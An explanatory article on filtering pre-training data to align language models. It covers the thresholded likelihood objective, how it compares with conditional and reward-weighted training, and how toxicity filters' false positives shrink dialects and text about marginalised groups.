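# Filtering pre-training data to align language models: the thresholded likelihood objective, its cost in capability and its effect on dialects and marginalised groups

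## What filtering pre-training data means and why it is called alignment

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a piece of text. The first and by far the largest stage of building one is pre-training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and adjust its parameters (its internal numbers) so that at each position it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed text as probable as possible. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. Filtering pre-training data means scoring the documents before pre-training and discarding some of them.

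Most of the text comes from the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of Common Crawl, the public archive most developers use, at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion added each month. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, gives a starting collection of 252.6 billion documents. No one can read that much text, so programs have to sort it.

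The pre-training objective measures only how closely a model's output resembles the training text. If people on the web usually answer a question with a popular mistake or an insult, that is the probable continuation, and a well-trained model will produce it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that tends to continue sloppy code with more sloppy code, even if the programmer wants good code. The objective favours this continuation because sloppy code usually follows sloppy code in the training text.

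Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured the same tendency for toxic language, which they define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. They drew 25 continuations for each of a large set of prompts from English web text and scored them with an automatic classifier. Their ordinarily trained model produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the non-toxic prompts. With no prompt, the figure was 16%, against 33% for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model whose training text contained about seven times the proportion of toxic documents. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if models imitate their training text.

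In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to behave as people want it to. Most alignment work happens in post-training. Korbak and colleagues argue for starting earlier, because large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data, and post-training must then undo what the model learned in pre-training. Language models imitate the text they are trained on, so deleting documents with unwanted content can make them less likely to produce it. This is why filtering, a form of data cleaning, counts as an alignment method.

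### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a community clinic publishes an English web page about sexual health. The page explains HIV testing, addresses gay men in particular, and includes visitors' comments, some of them in African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. How the page is treated depends on which developer's pipeline processes it. Developers generally run the filters that need little compute first, then run the more demanding ones on whatever is left.

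Some developers first check whether they have permission to use a page. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, describes checking each site's robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what they may collect. If the owner had barred AI crawlers by January 2025, the developers deleted the site's older copies too, which removed about 8% of the English tokens. The clinic has not barred any crawlers, so its page passes this check.

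Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that the page is in English, and the developer sets the minimum probability for keeping it. Albalak and colleagues report minimums of 0.99 for C4, a widely used web corpus, 0.65 for RefinedWeb and 0.5 for Dolma. Even the 0.5 threshold removed 61.7% of the web pages. Language classifiers are less reliable on minority dialects, and Albalak and colleagues note that a lower threshold reduces this bias. If the clinic's page had enough comments in AAL, it could pass at 0.5 but fail at 0.99.

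The next filters use crude counts. C4's developers dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. Other developers drop documents of under 50 words, or documents in which one repeated line makes up more than 30% of the text. Deduplication removes copies, and none of these steps affects the clinic.

A blocklist is a list of words whose presence is enough to have a document removed or sent for further checks. C4's developers removed any page containing even one word from a public list of obscenities. A frank page on sexual health could easily contain such a word, and removing it would be a false positive, meaning that the filter removed an acceptable document. Albalak and colleagues cite a warning from RefinedWeb's developers that blocklists catch too much legal and medical text. Developers still use word lists. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for mobile phones, describes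 removing profane content with rules and lists.

If the page passes the blocklist, or the pipeline has none, a quality classifier scores it. OpenAI's method for GPT-3 is still the standard example. Its developers trained a small classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a collection of curated web pages from ordinary crawled pages, and used the classifier's output as the quality score. They also let through a few low-scoring documents at random. For the languages with the most text, the Apertus developers instead keep the highest-scoring 33% of documents for much of training and 10% in a later stage. A clinic page with chatty comments may or may not pass this step, because it does not look much like an encyclopedia.

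The last filter is the toxicity classifier. The Apertus developers trained one for each of nine languages, on texts that annotators had labelled for violence and abuse and for bias concerning race, gender, religion or ability. Any label above zero made a text a toxic example. They then discarded the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language, and according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026) the successor model uses the same filters. This threshold removes the same share of documents however toxic a language's web pages are, so whether the clinic's page is kept depends partly on the scores of other pages in its language. The page's subject also puts it at risk, since toxicity classifiers, as Welbl and colleagues point out, tend to produce false positives on words such as "gay".

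Each of these steps has a scorer and a rule for using the score. The score is called the reward here, with higher meaning better, and the cut-off is called the threshold. Documents that score above the threshold enter training, and those below it are left out.

### Quality, values and dangerous knowledge

Filters that work the same way can have different aims. A quality filter removes text that is badly written, uninformative or unlike a chosen set of good texts. A value filter removes text that someone judges harmful or contrary to chosen values, such as hate speech. A knowledge filter removes text on a particular subject, such as the engineering of dangerous pathogens, even if it is courteous and well edited. Developers who use knowledge filters distinguish the target domain, which is the knowledge they want to keep out of the model, from the retained domain, which is the knowledge they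 want to leave intact, such as the rest of biology.

When a value filter makes a model worse at some task, that is an unwanted side effect. But a knowledge filter is meant to make the model worse in the target domain, so only losses in the retained domain count against it.

In practice, filtering for quality and filtering to reduce harm overlap. The Apertus developers did not apply their toxicity filter to web text that an educational-quality classifier had already selected, because they considered that selection sufficient. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, likewise count quality filtering among the eight harm-reduction strategies they found in 55 technical reports. They also ran several filters over text from Common Crawl samples that names identifiable people. The quality filters removed between 11% and 45% of this text, depending on the filter and the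 group of people, while the toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%. Quality filters can therefore change the make-up of a corpus much more than toxicity filters can.

Quality filtering is not neutral, because a classifier of the GPT-3 type measures how closely text resembles a reference collection that somebody chose. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that "high-quality" has no settled definition and use it to mean text that people wrote and probably edited, which favours those with access to editors. They cite Gururangan and colleagues (2022), who rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to papers from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

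Defining quality as whatever improves the finished model's benchmark scores still requires a judgement, because someone has to choose the benchmarks. Albalak and colleagues adopt the view that the best training set is the one that most closely matches the text on which the model will be evaluated. On that view, whoever picks the evaluation has already decided which readers and writers the model is for.

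Many developers do not publish their filtering choices, so outsiders cannot examine them. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports do not describe any filtering for harm. Public knowledge of filtering therefore relies heavily on open projects and academic reconstructions.

### The claim and its sources

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Responsible LLMs*, give the case for and against filtering as alignment. They describe pre-training as maximum likelihood estimation and filtering as the same estimation "only on instances whose rewards exceed certain thresholds", which Korbak and colleagues had earlier written as a formula. Wang and colleagues also describe two related methods. In unlikelihood training, developers keep the bad text but train the model to make it less probable. In conditional training, they keep all the text,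 mark each segment as good or bad, and ask the finished model for good text.

Wang and colleagues give two warnings about the three methods as a group. The methods bring an "inevitable trade-off" between capability and adherence to values, and they risk further marginalising under-privileged communities and their dialects. Both warnings are plausible, but the cited works support them unevenly.

The survey calls the trade-off "inevitable" and cites Korbak and colleagues, who pre-trained small models with several of these objectives and compared them. Filtering caused the largest loss of capability of any method on two of three tasks. Conditional training, however, mostly matched ordinary pre-training, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment and capability "might not be at odds" on many practical tasks. For conditional training, one of the three methods, their results are evidence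 against the survey's claim.

For the harm to communities and dialects they cite two works. The first, by Welbl and colleagues, is directly relevant. They trained models from scratch on C4 after removing documents above three different toxicity thresholds, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus, and they report that reducing toxicity also worsened coverage of text by and about marginalised groups. The second, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* by Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), involves no filtering before pre-training. Xu and colleagues started with the finished GPT-2 and either trained it further on non-toxic comments, steered its output as it wrote, or picked the least toxic of ten attempts. The confusion is understandable because the further training is called "domain-adaptive pretraining". Their explanation of the harm could still apply to filtering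 by analogy, since toxicity datasets label AAL and mentions of minorities as toxic too often, and any method that relies on those labels may repeat the error. For conditional training, Xu and colleagues offer only a prediction.

Wang and colleagues' oddest citation is the one for filtering itself, Solaiman and Dennison's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), which describes a fine-tuning method and filters no pre-training data. Solaiman and Dennison started with GPT-3 models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had already pre-trained. They chose positions on sensitive topics, had a professional writer answer 80 questions in keeping with those positions, and trained the models a little further on the answers. They present this form of post-training as an alternative to training from scratch, partly because it is hard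 to assemble a pre-training corpus that reflects the desired behaviour.

Wang and colleagues correctly describe the work as fine-tuning in their later section on toxicity. They may have taken the filtering label from Korbak and colleagues, who cite the work as fine-tuning in two places and as dataset filtering in a third. On most capability tests, the largest fine-tuned model stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a reader who took this for a result about filtering would conclude that filtering barely reduces capability. Longpre and colleagues (2024), whom Wang and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the survey, would have been a better citation because they removed toxic text before pre-training. They found both less toxic output and weaker performance on some other tasks.

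Testing the claim takes several kinds of evidence. A derivation from the objective can show what an ideal learner would learn from the remaining text, but not how closely a real network approximates that learner. In controlled experiments, researchers train otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text, so they can attribute differences to the filter, though usually at a scale far below that of commercial models. Audits of filters and corpora can show whose writing the filters remove, but not whether the model is worse as a result. Tests of finished models on dialects and on mentions of particular groups come closest to what users encounter, but they can't isolate the cause of poor performance, which may be the pre-training filter, post-training, or the scarcity of some people's writing on the web before any filtering.

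## What the thresholded objective teaches a model, in theory

In ordinary pre-training, developers adjust a model to make the sum of log π(x) over all documents as large as possible, where π(x) is the probability the model gives to document x. A language model works from left to right, so log π(x) is itself a sum with one term for each token: the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token after the ones before it. In the filtered version, as Korbak and colleagues write it, a document contributes

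log π(x) if R(x) > t, and 0 otherwise.

Here R(x) is the document's reward and t is the threshold. Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences (or lines, for computer code), scored every sentence, and used the average as R(x). They set t at a chosen percentile of the rewards in the corpus. Documents below the threshold add zero to the objective, so in practice they deleted those documents and trained on the rest several times over, until the model had processed as many tokens as an unfiltered model would.

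A discarded document contributes zero to the objective whatever probability the model gives it, so training never pushes that probability down directly. The only downward pressure is indirect, because probabilities must add up to one and any probability assigned to discarded text is unavailable for the text that is kept.

### The distribution an ideal learner reaches

Suppose the learner has unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution over texts. Let p(x) be the share of document x in the original collection, and let Z be the retained share, meaning the total probability of the documents that pass. Probability on discarded text earns nothing, so the ideal learner moves all of it to accepted text. Within the accepted text the usual rule of maximum likelihood applies, and the best score comes from matching the observed frequencies. The result is

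p_t(x) = p(x)/Z if R(x) > t, and 0 otherwise.

For example, a corpus might contain only four distinct texts, A, B, C and D, which make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of it and have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, only A and B pass, so Z = 0.8. The ideal model produces A with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and it never produces C or D. A has a higher reward than B but is five-thirds as likely, just as it was before filtering, because the size of a reward above the threshold makes no difference.

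There is a sense in which p_t is the gentlest possible way to exclude the unwanted text. The standard measure of how far a distribution q lies from p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p). It is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over texts drawn from q. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Now let q be any distribution that puts all its probability on accepted text. On accepted text p(x) = Z·p_t(x), so ln(q(x)/p(x)) = ln(q(x)/p_t(x)) − ln Z. Averaging both sides over q gives

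KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_t) − ln Z.

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p_t. So p_t is the closest distribution to p that is confined to accepted text, and its distance from p is −ln Z, which in the example is −ln 0.8, or 0.223 nats. A model that divided its output equally between A and B would also avoid C and D, but its distance from p would be 0.255 nats. The extra 0.032 comes from changing the balance between A and B, which isn't necessary to avoid C and D.

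Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use a more general form of this result, which also covers constraints such as "half of the texts should mention a woman". They start from the distribution of a trained language model instead of a corpus, but the algebra is the same.

They also tested how closely a real network approaches the ideal. They drew a million samples from the small version of GPT-2, kept the roughly 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of these. Every training text contained the word, so the ideal model would always produce it. When the network best predicted held-out samples, only about 56% of its outputs contained the word. The percentage rose with more training, but by then the network was memorising its examples. The figure does not carry over to pre-training, because this was fine-tuning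 on a few thousand texts, starting from a model that could already write without the word. But the experiment does show that a network trained only on accepted text can still produce text that the filter would reject.

### Why this is not the statistician's problem of truncated data

Statisticians have long worked with data that is missing everything outside a certain set, and their usual formula closely resembles the filtered objective. Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples*, describe a case from 1897. Francis Galton had the running times of American trotting horses, but only of those that had covered a mile in at most two and a half minutes. He wanted the mean and spread for all the horses, though nobody had recorded or counted the slower ones.

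To do this by maximum likelihood, the statistician has to allow for the selection. Let S be the set of values that get recorded, and π(S) the total probability that the model gives to that set. Each observation then contributes

log π(x) − log π(S).

The second term removes the reward for concentrating probability on S. In the four-text example, p_t has a higher average score under the filtered objective (−0.529) than the original distribution p (−0.708). Subtracting log π(S) brings both to −0.529, so the corrected objective favours neither. Any distribution in which A is five-thirds as likely as B gets this same score, whatever probabilities it assigns to C and D.

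Galton could choose among the candidates because he assumed that the times followed a normal curve, and the shape of part of a normal curve determines the rest. Daskalakis and colleagues use this property in an efficient algorithm for estimating normal distributions in many dimensions. The algorithm requires a way to check whether any given point belongs to S, and S must have more than a negligible probability. They also prove that if S is unknown and may be any set, even infinitely many observations cannot guarantee a rough estimate, in any number of dimensions.

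Later work avoids the second result by assuming more about S. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024) gives algorithms for when S is unknown but comes from a restricted family of sets. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) does the same for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the normal distribution. In all this work, recovery depends on a formula that relates the missing part of the distribution to the visible part. A flexible language model has no such formula linking the probability of a recipe to that of an insult.

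A developer who filters has the opposite aim from Galton's and wants the model to learn the truncated distribution. The objective therefore leaves out the correction term, log π(S), so that training rewards the model for moving probability into the accepted set. With the correction, training would not push an unrestricted model to stop producing the discarded text.

### Soft weights and labels

A threshold treats a document with a reward just above t like an excellent one, and a document just below t like the worst in the corpus. Reward weighting replaces this jump with a gradual scale. Each text counts in proportion to exp(R(x)/β), where β is a positive number that the developer chooses, and the ideal distribution becomes

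p(x)·exp(R(x)/β)/Z_β,

with Z_β as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A very large β leaves the corpus almost unchanged, while a β close to zero concentrates nearly all the probability on the texts with the highest reward.

| | Reward | Original corpus | Threshold at 0.5 | Soft weights, β = 0.5 | Highest reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.652 | 1 |
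| Text B | 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.262 | 0 |
| Text C | 0.4 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Text D | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Average reward | | 0.725 | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.900 |
| Distance from the original, in nats | | 0 | 0.223 | 0.068 | 0.693 |

In this example, soft weighting achieves most of the gain in average reward at less than a third of the distance. But it excludes nothing, so if D is a threat, the model still produces it about once in 76 texts. Unlike the threshold, soft weighting also favours A over B more strongly than the corpus does. This extra preference for A is an advantage if the reward measures something real at every level, but it is noise if the scorer can only tell very bad texts from the rest.

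The soft distribution also appears in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a pre-trained model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from where it started. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows that the ideal outcome is the same formula, with the pre-trained model in place of p. Without the penalty, the ideal outcome is the last column of the table, where the model produces its single best text every time. A threshold never causes this collapse, because it preserves the variety of the texts it accepts.

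Conditional training, which keeps all the text and marks it as good or bad, can use the same scorer and threshold. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model asked for good text gives text x the probability

p(x | good) = p(x)·p(good | x)/p(good).

If the mark depends only on whether the reward exceeds t, then p(good | x) is one for accepted documents and zero for the others, and p(good) is Z, so the right-hand side is p_t. In the example, the model writes A and B with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375 when asked for good text, just like the filtered model. When asked for bad text, it would write C and D with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, whereas the filtered model has learned nothing about C and D.

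For an ideal learner, then, filtering and conditional training lead to the same "good" distribution. Korbak and colleagues find that conditional training usually preserves more capability, so the explanation must lie in something the ideal ignores, possibly limited data. For example, a rude forum post might contain the only clear explanation of how to fix some software fault. A filter deletes the explanation along with the rudeness. In conditional training, the post still adjusts the same parameters that the model uses for polite text, so the model may be able to give the fix politely. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because p(x | good) strictly contains the fix only if some accepted document does. The hope is that a real network will generalise in a way that an ideal learner has no need to, since the ideal learner only reproduces frequencies.

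Korbak and colleagues mark sentences rather than whole documents, which changes the answer slightly. Suppose that half of all two-sentence comments open with a plain question and half with a sarcastic one. Both openings are acceptable, but half of the sarcastic ones lead to an insult. If the developer deletes every comment that contains an insult, two plain openings remain for every sarcastic one, so sarcastic openings fall from a half to a third. If the developer instead asks the model for a good sentence at each step, sarcastic openings stay at a half and only the sentences that follow them improve, because each sentence is marked without regard to what comes next. Korbak and colleagues' version of reward weighting has the same property, because it weights each sentence by that sentence's own reward.

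Unlikelihood training, which Wang and colleagues list beside these methods, has no such simple target. For sentences below the threshold, the developer rewards the model for giving probability to any token except the one that appears. If there were only two possible tokens, each occurrence of one in a bad sentence would count like an extra occurrence of the other in a good sentence, multiplied by a chosen weight. The method penalises every token in a bad sentence, so it lowers the probability of "the" and "of" as well as the insult, unless these common words occur often enough at similar places in good sentences to make up for it.

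### One sentence in a long document

The derivation treats R(x) as given, but Korbak and colleagues compute it by averaging the rewards of a document's sentences, so a document can pass the threshold even if one sentence is very toxic. Suppose each sentence's reward is one minus its estimated probability of being toxic, and the threshold is 0.95. If a 50-sentence article has 49 harmless sentences with a reward of 0.99 each and one threat with a reward of 0.02, its average is 0.971. The article passes, and the model trains on the threat just as it does on the other sentences.

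A ten-sentence news item that quotes the same threat to report an arrest averages 0.893, so the filter discards it. Only the amount of text around the threat differs between the two cases. With these numbers, a document containing the threat needs at least 25 sentences to pass the filter.

A page can also fail without containing any bad sentences. If the clinic's page on sexual health has 20 sentences, and each gets a reward of 0.94 because words such as "gay" slightly lower the score, the average is 0.94 and the filter removes the page, even though every sentence in it scores far higher than the threat in the article that passed.

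A stricter threshold closes the first gap but widens the second. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues list a threshold of 0.00078, which only makes sense as a maximum average probability of toxicity. At that level, a document containing one sentence scored as 95% likely to be toxic would need more than 1,200 other sentences scored at zero to pass. The filtered corpus could contain very few threats, but it would also exclude many harmless pages. A developer could instead judge each document by its worst sentence, but that would discard both the article and the news item. Conditional training marks individual sentences, so the developer doesn't have to choose between the average and the worst sentence. This is a practical reason to prefer it, separate from any argument about the ideal distribution.

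### What the objective leaves open

People usually give a language model a prompt and want a continuation. If at least some accepted documents begin with that prompt, the distribution of continuations under p_t is the original one, with each continuation reweighted by how often documents that begin with the prompt and continue that way pass the filter.

The reweighting can be large. In an invented example, 1,000 documents open with a certain insult. In 900 of them more abuse follows, and in the other 100 the writer is quoting the insult and goes on to discuss it. The filter removes 95% of the abusive documents and 10% of the discussions, leaving 45 and 90. The share of documents in which abuse follows the insult therefore falls from 90% to a third. This changes the model's response to a toxic prompt in the way the filter's designers would want, but only because some documents containing the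 insult got through.

If none get through, the prompt has probability zero under p_t, and the continuation is undefined. The trained model will still produce something, since a network always gives some probability to every next token, but the objective doesn't determine what. Two models can match p_t perfectly and respond to the prompt in entirely different ways.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a miniature language whose sentences are strings of a's and b's that follow two rules. The numbers of a's and b's must match, and no a may come after a b. They trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on correct sentences only. When given prompts that had already broken the second rule, it still made the numbers match in 43.7% of cases. They trained two more models with an extra term in the objective, which taught one model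 helpful completions of such prompts and the other harmful ones. All three models reached the same, lowest possible loss, the measure that developers minimise, on ordinary test sentences, but their success on the rule-breaking prompts differed widely.

The network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in one way and not another, determines what the objective leaves open. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of network on six such languages and found no overall winner. Transformers did best on the more complex languages and badly on the simplest. In one language, where every sentence starts with b and has an even number of a's, the Transformer and an older design, the LSTM, had practically the same test loss (0.277 and 0.276). When the prompt wrongly started with a, the LSTM still kept the number of a's even 86%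 of the time and the Transformer 45%. Nobody could have predicted either figure from the loss, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of the broken rule, because the Transformer also did poorly on correct prompts in this language.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model ought to follow the simplest rules consistent with its training data. That may be reasonable for strings of a's and b's, but it is less clear what the simplest continuation of an insult would be for a model that has never seen one. It might be a polite reply, because everything in the training text is polite, or more insults, because texts usually continue in the style they begin in.

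The objective constrains a model's behaviour on very rare prompts almost as little as on impossible ones. If a prompt opens one accepted document in a million, an error of 5 nats in the model's continuations of it changes the overall objective by only 0.000005 nats. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a distribution that has this ability in a simplified setting. For any tolerance, however small, they construct a second distribution that is within that tolerance of the first but gives the wrong answer to sufficiently long prompts.

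The effect on a dialect depends on which documents the filter removes. If it removes every document in the dialect, the objective does not determine how the model should continue a message written in it. If it removes many of the documents regardless of their content, the ideal model will use the dialect less often when it writes unprompted, but p_t(continuation | prompt) will stay the same for prompts in the dialect, even if only a thousandth of the documents survive. If it removes mainly the informal or angry documents, the ideal model will learn that people who write in the dialect are always formal and calm.

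The reassuring result in the second case assumes unlimited data. A real model that sees a tenth as much of a dialect has a tenth as many examples to learn its grammar from. Losing share therefore does harm mostly because data is limited, while selective removal would do harm however much text the developer collected.

−ln Z depends only on how much text the filter removes, not on which text, so it does not measure lost capability. Discarding text D in the example gives a distance of 0.051 nats whether D is a threat or the only chemistry lesson in the corpus. A toxicity filter that discards 5% of documents has the same distance, while a quality filter that keeps the best 10% has a distance of 2.3 nats, about 45 times as much. The Apertus developers use both, and they apply the quality filter because they expect it to make the model better. −ln Z also does not measure how hard the target is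 to learn. Khalifa and colleagues imagine a filter that accepts or rejects each sentence according to a hash, a calculation that scrambles its characters into an effectively random number. No ordinary network would learn which sentences such a filter keeps, but if it kept half of them, the distance would be only 0.69 nats.

Korbak and colleagues use a different divergence, KL(GPT-3‖π), as one of their measures of capability, with the order of the two distributions reversed. They estimated it by drawing 4,096 samples from GPT-3, then a highly capable model, and using the probabilities that their own models gave to those samples. If GPT-3 sometimes produces text that the filter excludes, a model that had perfectly learned p_t would give that text probability zero, and its divergence from GPT-3 would be infinite, however well it could answer questions. Real networks never reach zero, but the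 measure is still biased against models trained on filtered text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it favours models trained as GPT-3 was, so they also use ordinary benchmarks. The "inevitable" trade-off between capability and values in Wang and colleagues' survey therefore does not follow from the objective. Whether a filter reduces capability depends on what the model would have learned from the discarded text and whether it can learn the same things from the remaining text.

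### When the scorer makes mistakes

R(x) is the scorer's output, and the derivation does not require it to be accurate. The ideal model learns the distribution of text whose score passes the threshold. If the scorer wrongly rates a dialect as hostile, p_t contains less of that dialect, and a better learner will reproduce the error more faithfully.

In an invented example, a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 5% are in a dialect and the rest in the mainstream variety. In each group, 5% of the documents are toxic. The scorer removes 90% of the toxic documents in each group, but it also removes 2% of the clean mainstream documents and 20% of the clean dialect documents.

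| | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, clean | 902,500 | 18,050 | 884,450 |
| Mainstream, toxic | 47,500 | 42,750 | 4,750 |
| Dialect, clean | 47,500 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
| Dialect, toxic | 2,500 | 2,250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 72,550 | 927,450 |

By its own standard the filter succeeds, cutting toxic documents from 5% of the corpus to 0.54% while keeping 93% of the corpus. But 38% of the documents it removes are clean, as are 81% of the dialect documents it removes. The dialect's share of the corpus falls only from 5% to 4.12%, yet the filter removes nearly one in four dialect documents, compared with about one in sixteen mainstream documents, although documents from the two groups are equally likely to be toxic.

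The general formula needs four numbers for each group g: its original share w_g, the fraction τ_g of its documents that are toxic, the fraction d_g of those that the scorer catches, and the fraction f_g of its clean documents that the scorer wrongly removes. The fraction of the group's documents that survives is

k_g = τ_g(1 − d_g) + (1 − τ_g)(1 − f_g).

The retained share Z is the sum of w_g·k_g over all groups, and group g's new share is w_g·k_g/Z. For the dialect, k is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.765, and for the mainstream variety it is 0.936. Z is therefore 0.927, and the dialect's share falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.765/0.927, or 4.12%. A group loses share whenever its k is below Z, the average k for the corpus.

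When most documents are clean, k_g depends much more on the false-positive rate f_g than on the detection rate d_g. In the example, raising the dialect's false-positive rate by ten percentage points removes another 4,750 of its documents, while raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% removes another 250.

An auditor who knows only that a group has lost share can't tell whether the scorer is biased or the group's content really differs. A perfect scorer, with no false positives, would reduce the dialect's share to the same 4.12% if 22% of the dialect documents really were toxic. To tell which explanation is right, the auditor needs people who understand the dialect to reliably label a sample of the removed documents.

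Moving the threshold changes all the error rates together. Suppose that the toxicity scores of clean mainstream, clean dialect and toxic documents each follow a bell curve of the same width (standard deviation), with centres that produce the rates above. The second row in this table is the original example, and each row makes the filter half a standard deviation stricter than the row above.

| Toxic documents caught | Clean mainstream removed | Clean dialect removed | Toxic share left | Dialect share left | Clean share of removed text |
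|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.5% | 9% | 1.16% | 4.60% | 18% |
| 90% | 2% | 20% | 0.54% | 4.12% | 38% |
| 96% | 6% | 37% | 0.23% | 3.41% | 60% |
| 99% | 15% | 56% | 0.06% | 2.65% | 77% |

Each step removes fewer additional toxic documents and more clean ones. Going from the first row to the second removes about three clean documents for every additional toxic one. The next step removes about 15, and the last about 60. By then the dialect has lost almost half of its original share. The exact numbers depend on the bell curves, but the pattern is typical of any scorer whose curves overlap. A stricter threshold cuts further into the clean text, and it reaches the centre of the dialect's curve before the centre of the mainstream one.

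A developer who could recognise the dialect reliably might give it its own threshold. Lowering the false positive rate among clean dialect documents to 2%, the same as for the mainstream, would mean catching only about 53% of the toxic dialect documents instead of 90%. The dialect's share of the corpus would then be 5.09%, slightly higher than before filtering, and the toxic share of the whole corpus would be 0.63% instead of 0.54%. Because the dialect is such a small part of the corpus, treating its clean documents equally adds little toxicity overall. But the additional toxic documents would all be in the dialect. About 2.5% of the remaining dialect documents would be toxic, against 0.5% of the others, so the model would learn a more hostile version of the dialect than of the mainstream variety. A better scorer would avoid this trade-off, whereas moving thresholds only changes who is harmed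 by the errors.

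## Experiments comparing filtering with other ways of using the same scores

An ideal learner reaches the same "good" distribution whether the developer deletes low-scoring text or labels it, so if one method reduces capability more than the other, the cause must be how real networks learn. Korbak and colleagues trained the same small network with ordinary maximum likelihood and with five methods that use scores: filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood training and two forms of reward weighting. The first form, reward-weighted regression, gives each sentence the exponential weight described above. The second, advantage-weighted regression, also trains the model to predict the reward, and bases the weight on how far a sentence's actual reward exceeds the prediction.

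Every model used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the most efficient amount for that size according to the scaling rules of the time. The models were very small even for 2023, with less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3.

### Three tasks and two measures

The first task was to avoid toxic text. Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, scored text by its estimated probability of being toxic. The second task was to avoid personal information. A program called Scrubadub detected email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, as well as names of people, places and organisations, and the score was the number of items per character. The third task was to write Python code that follows PEP8, the language's official style guide. A standard checking tool counted the violations per character. The researchers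 took 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, for the first two tasks and 1.5 million Python files from GitHub for the third.

Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds for each method. The filter they chose for personal information kept a document only if it averaged less than about one item per 3,500 characters. For Python, the limit was about one style violation per 420 characters. Conditional training was stricter but worked on single sentences or lines, marking them "bad" if they contained even one item or violation. For toxicity, it counted a sentence as good only if its estimated probability of being toxic was below 0.00056. The thresholds are listed as scores, not percentiles, so they do not show how much text the filter discarded or how many times the remaining text was repeated in training.

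They measured alignment by drawing 4,096 short samples from each model without a prompt and averaging the scores from the same scorers. They measured capability with the divergence from GPT-3 discussed above, replacing GPT-3 with OpenAI's code model Codex for the Python task. They also used these two measures to choose the thresholds, which biases the results in favour of every method with a threshold to tune. An appendix plots how both measures change as the threshold for filtering or conditional training rises.

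### What each method gained and lost

The average toxicity of the samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. Conditional training also had the best alignment score for personal information. Filtering came second on toxicity and personal information, and first on Python style. The scores for both methods were still improving when training ended. The two weighting methods improved alignment only slightly and reduced capability a good deal. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but did little on the other two tasks.

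The ranking was similar when an adversarial model wrote the prompts. Korbak and colleagues had another OpenAI model, InstructGPT, write prompts likely to provoke bad output, and over ten rounds they fed the most successful ones back to it as examples. Filtering and conditional training were generally the most robust, although unlikelihood training beat both on toxicity and was the worst method on personal information. With every method, the adversary was still finding more damaging prompts in the tenth round.

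Filtering did worst of all the methods on capability for personal information and Python, as measured by divergence from GPT-3 or Codex. It looked less harmful on the benchmarks. One of these was GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which researchers fine-tune a model before testing it. Korbak and colleagues used eight of the tasks and repeated each fine-tuning three times.

| Average GLUE score | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
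|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

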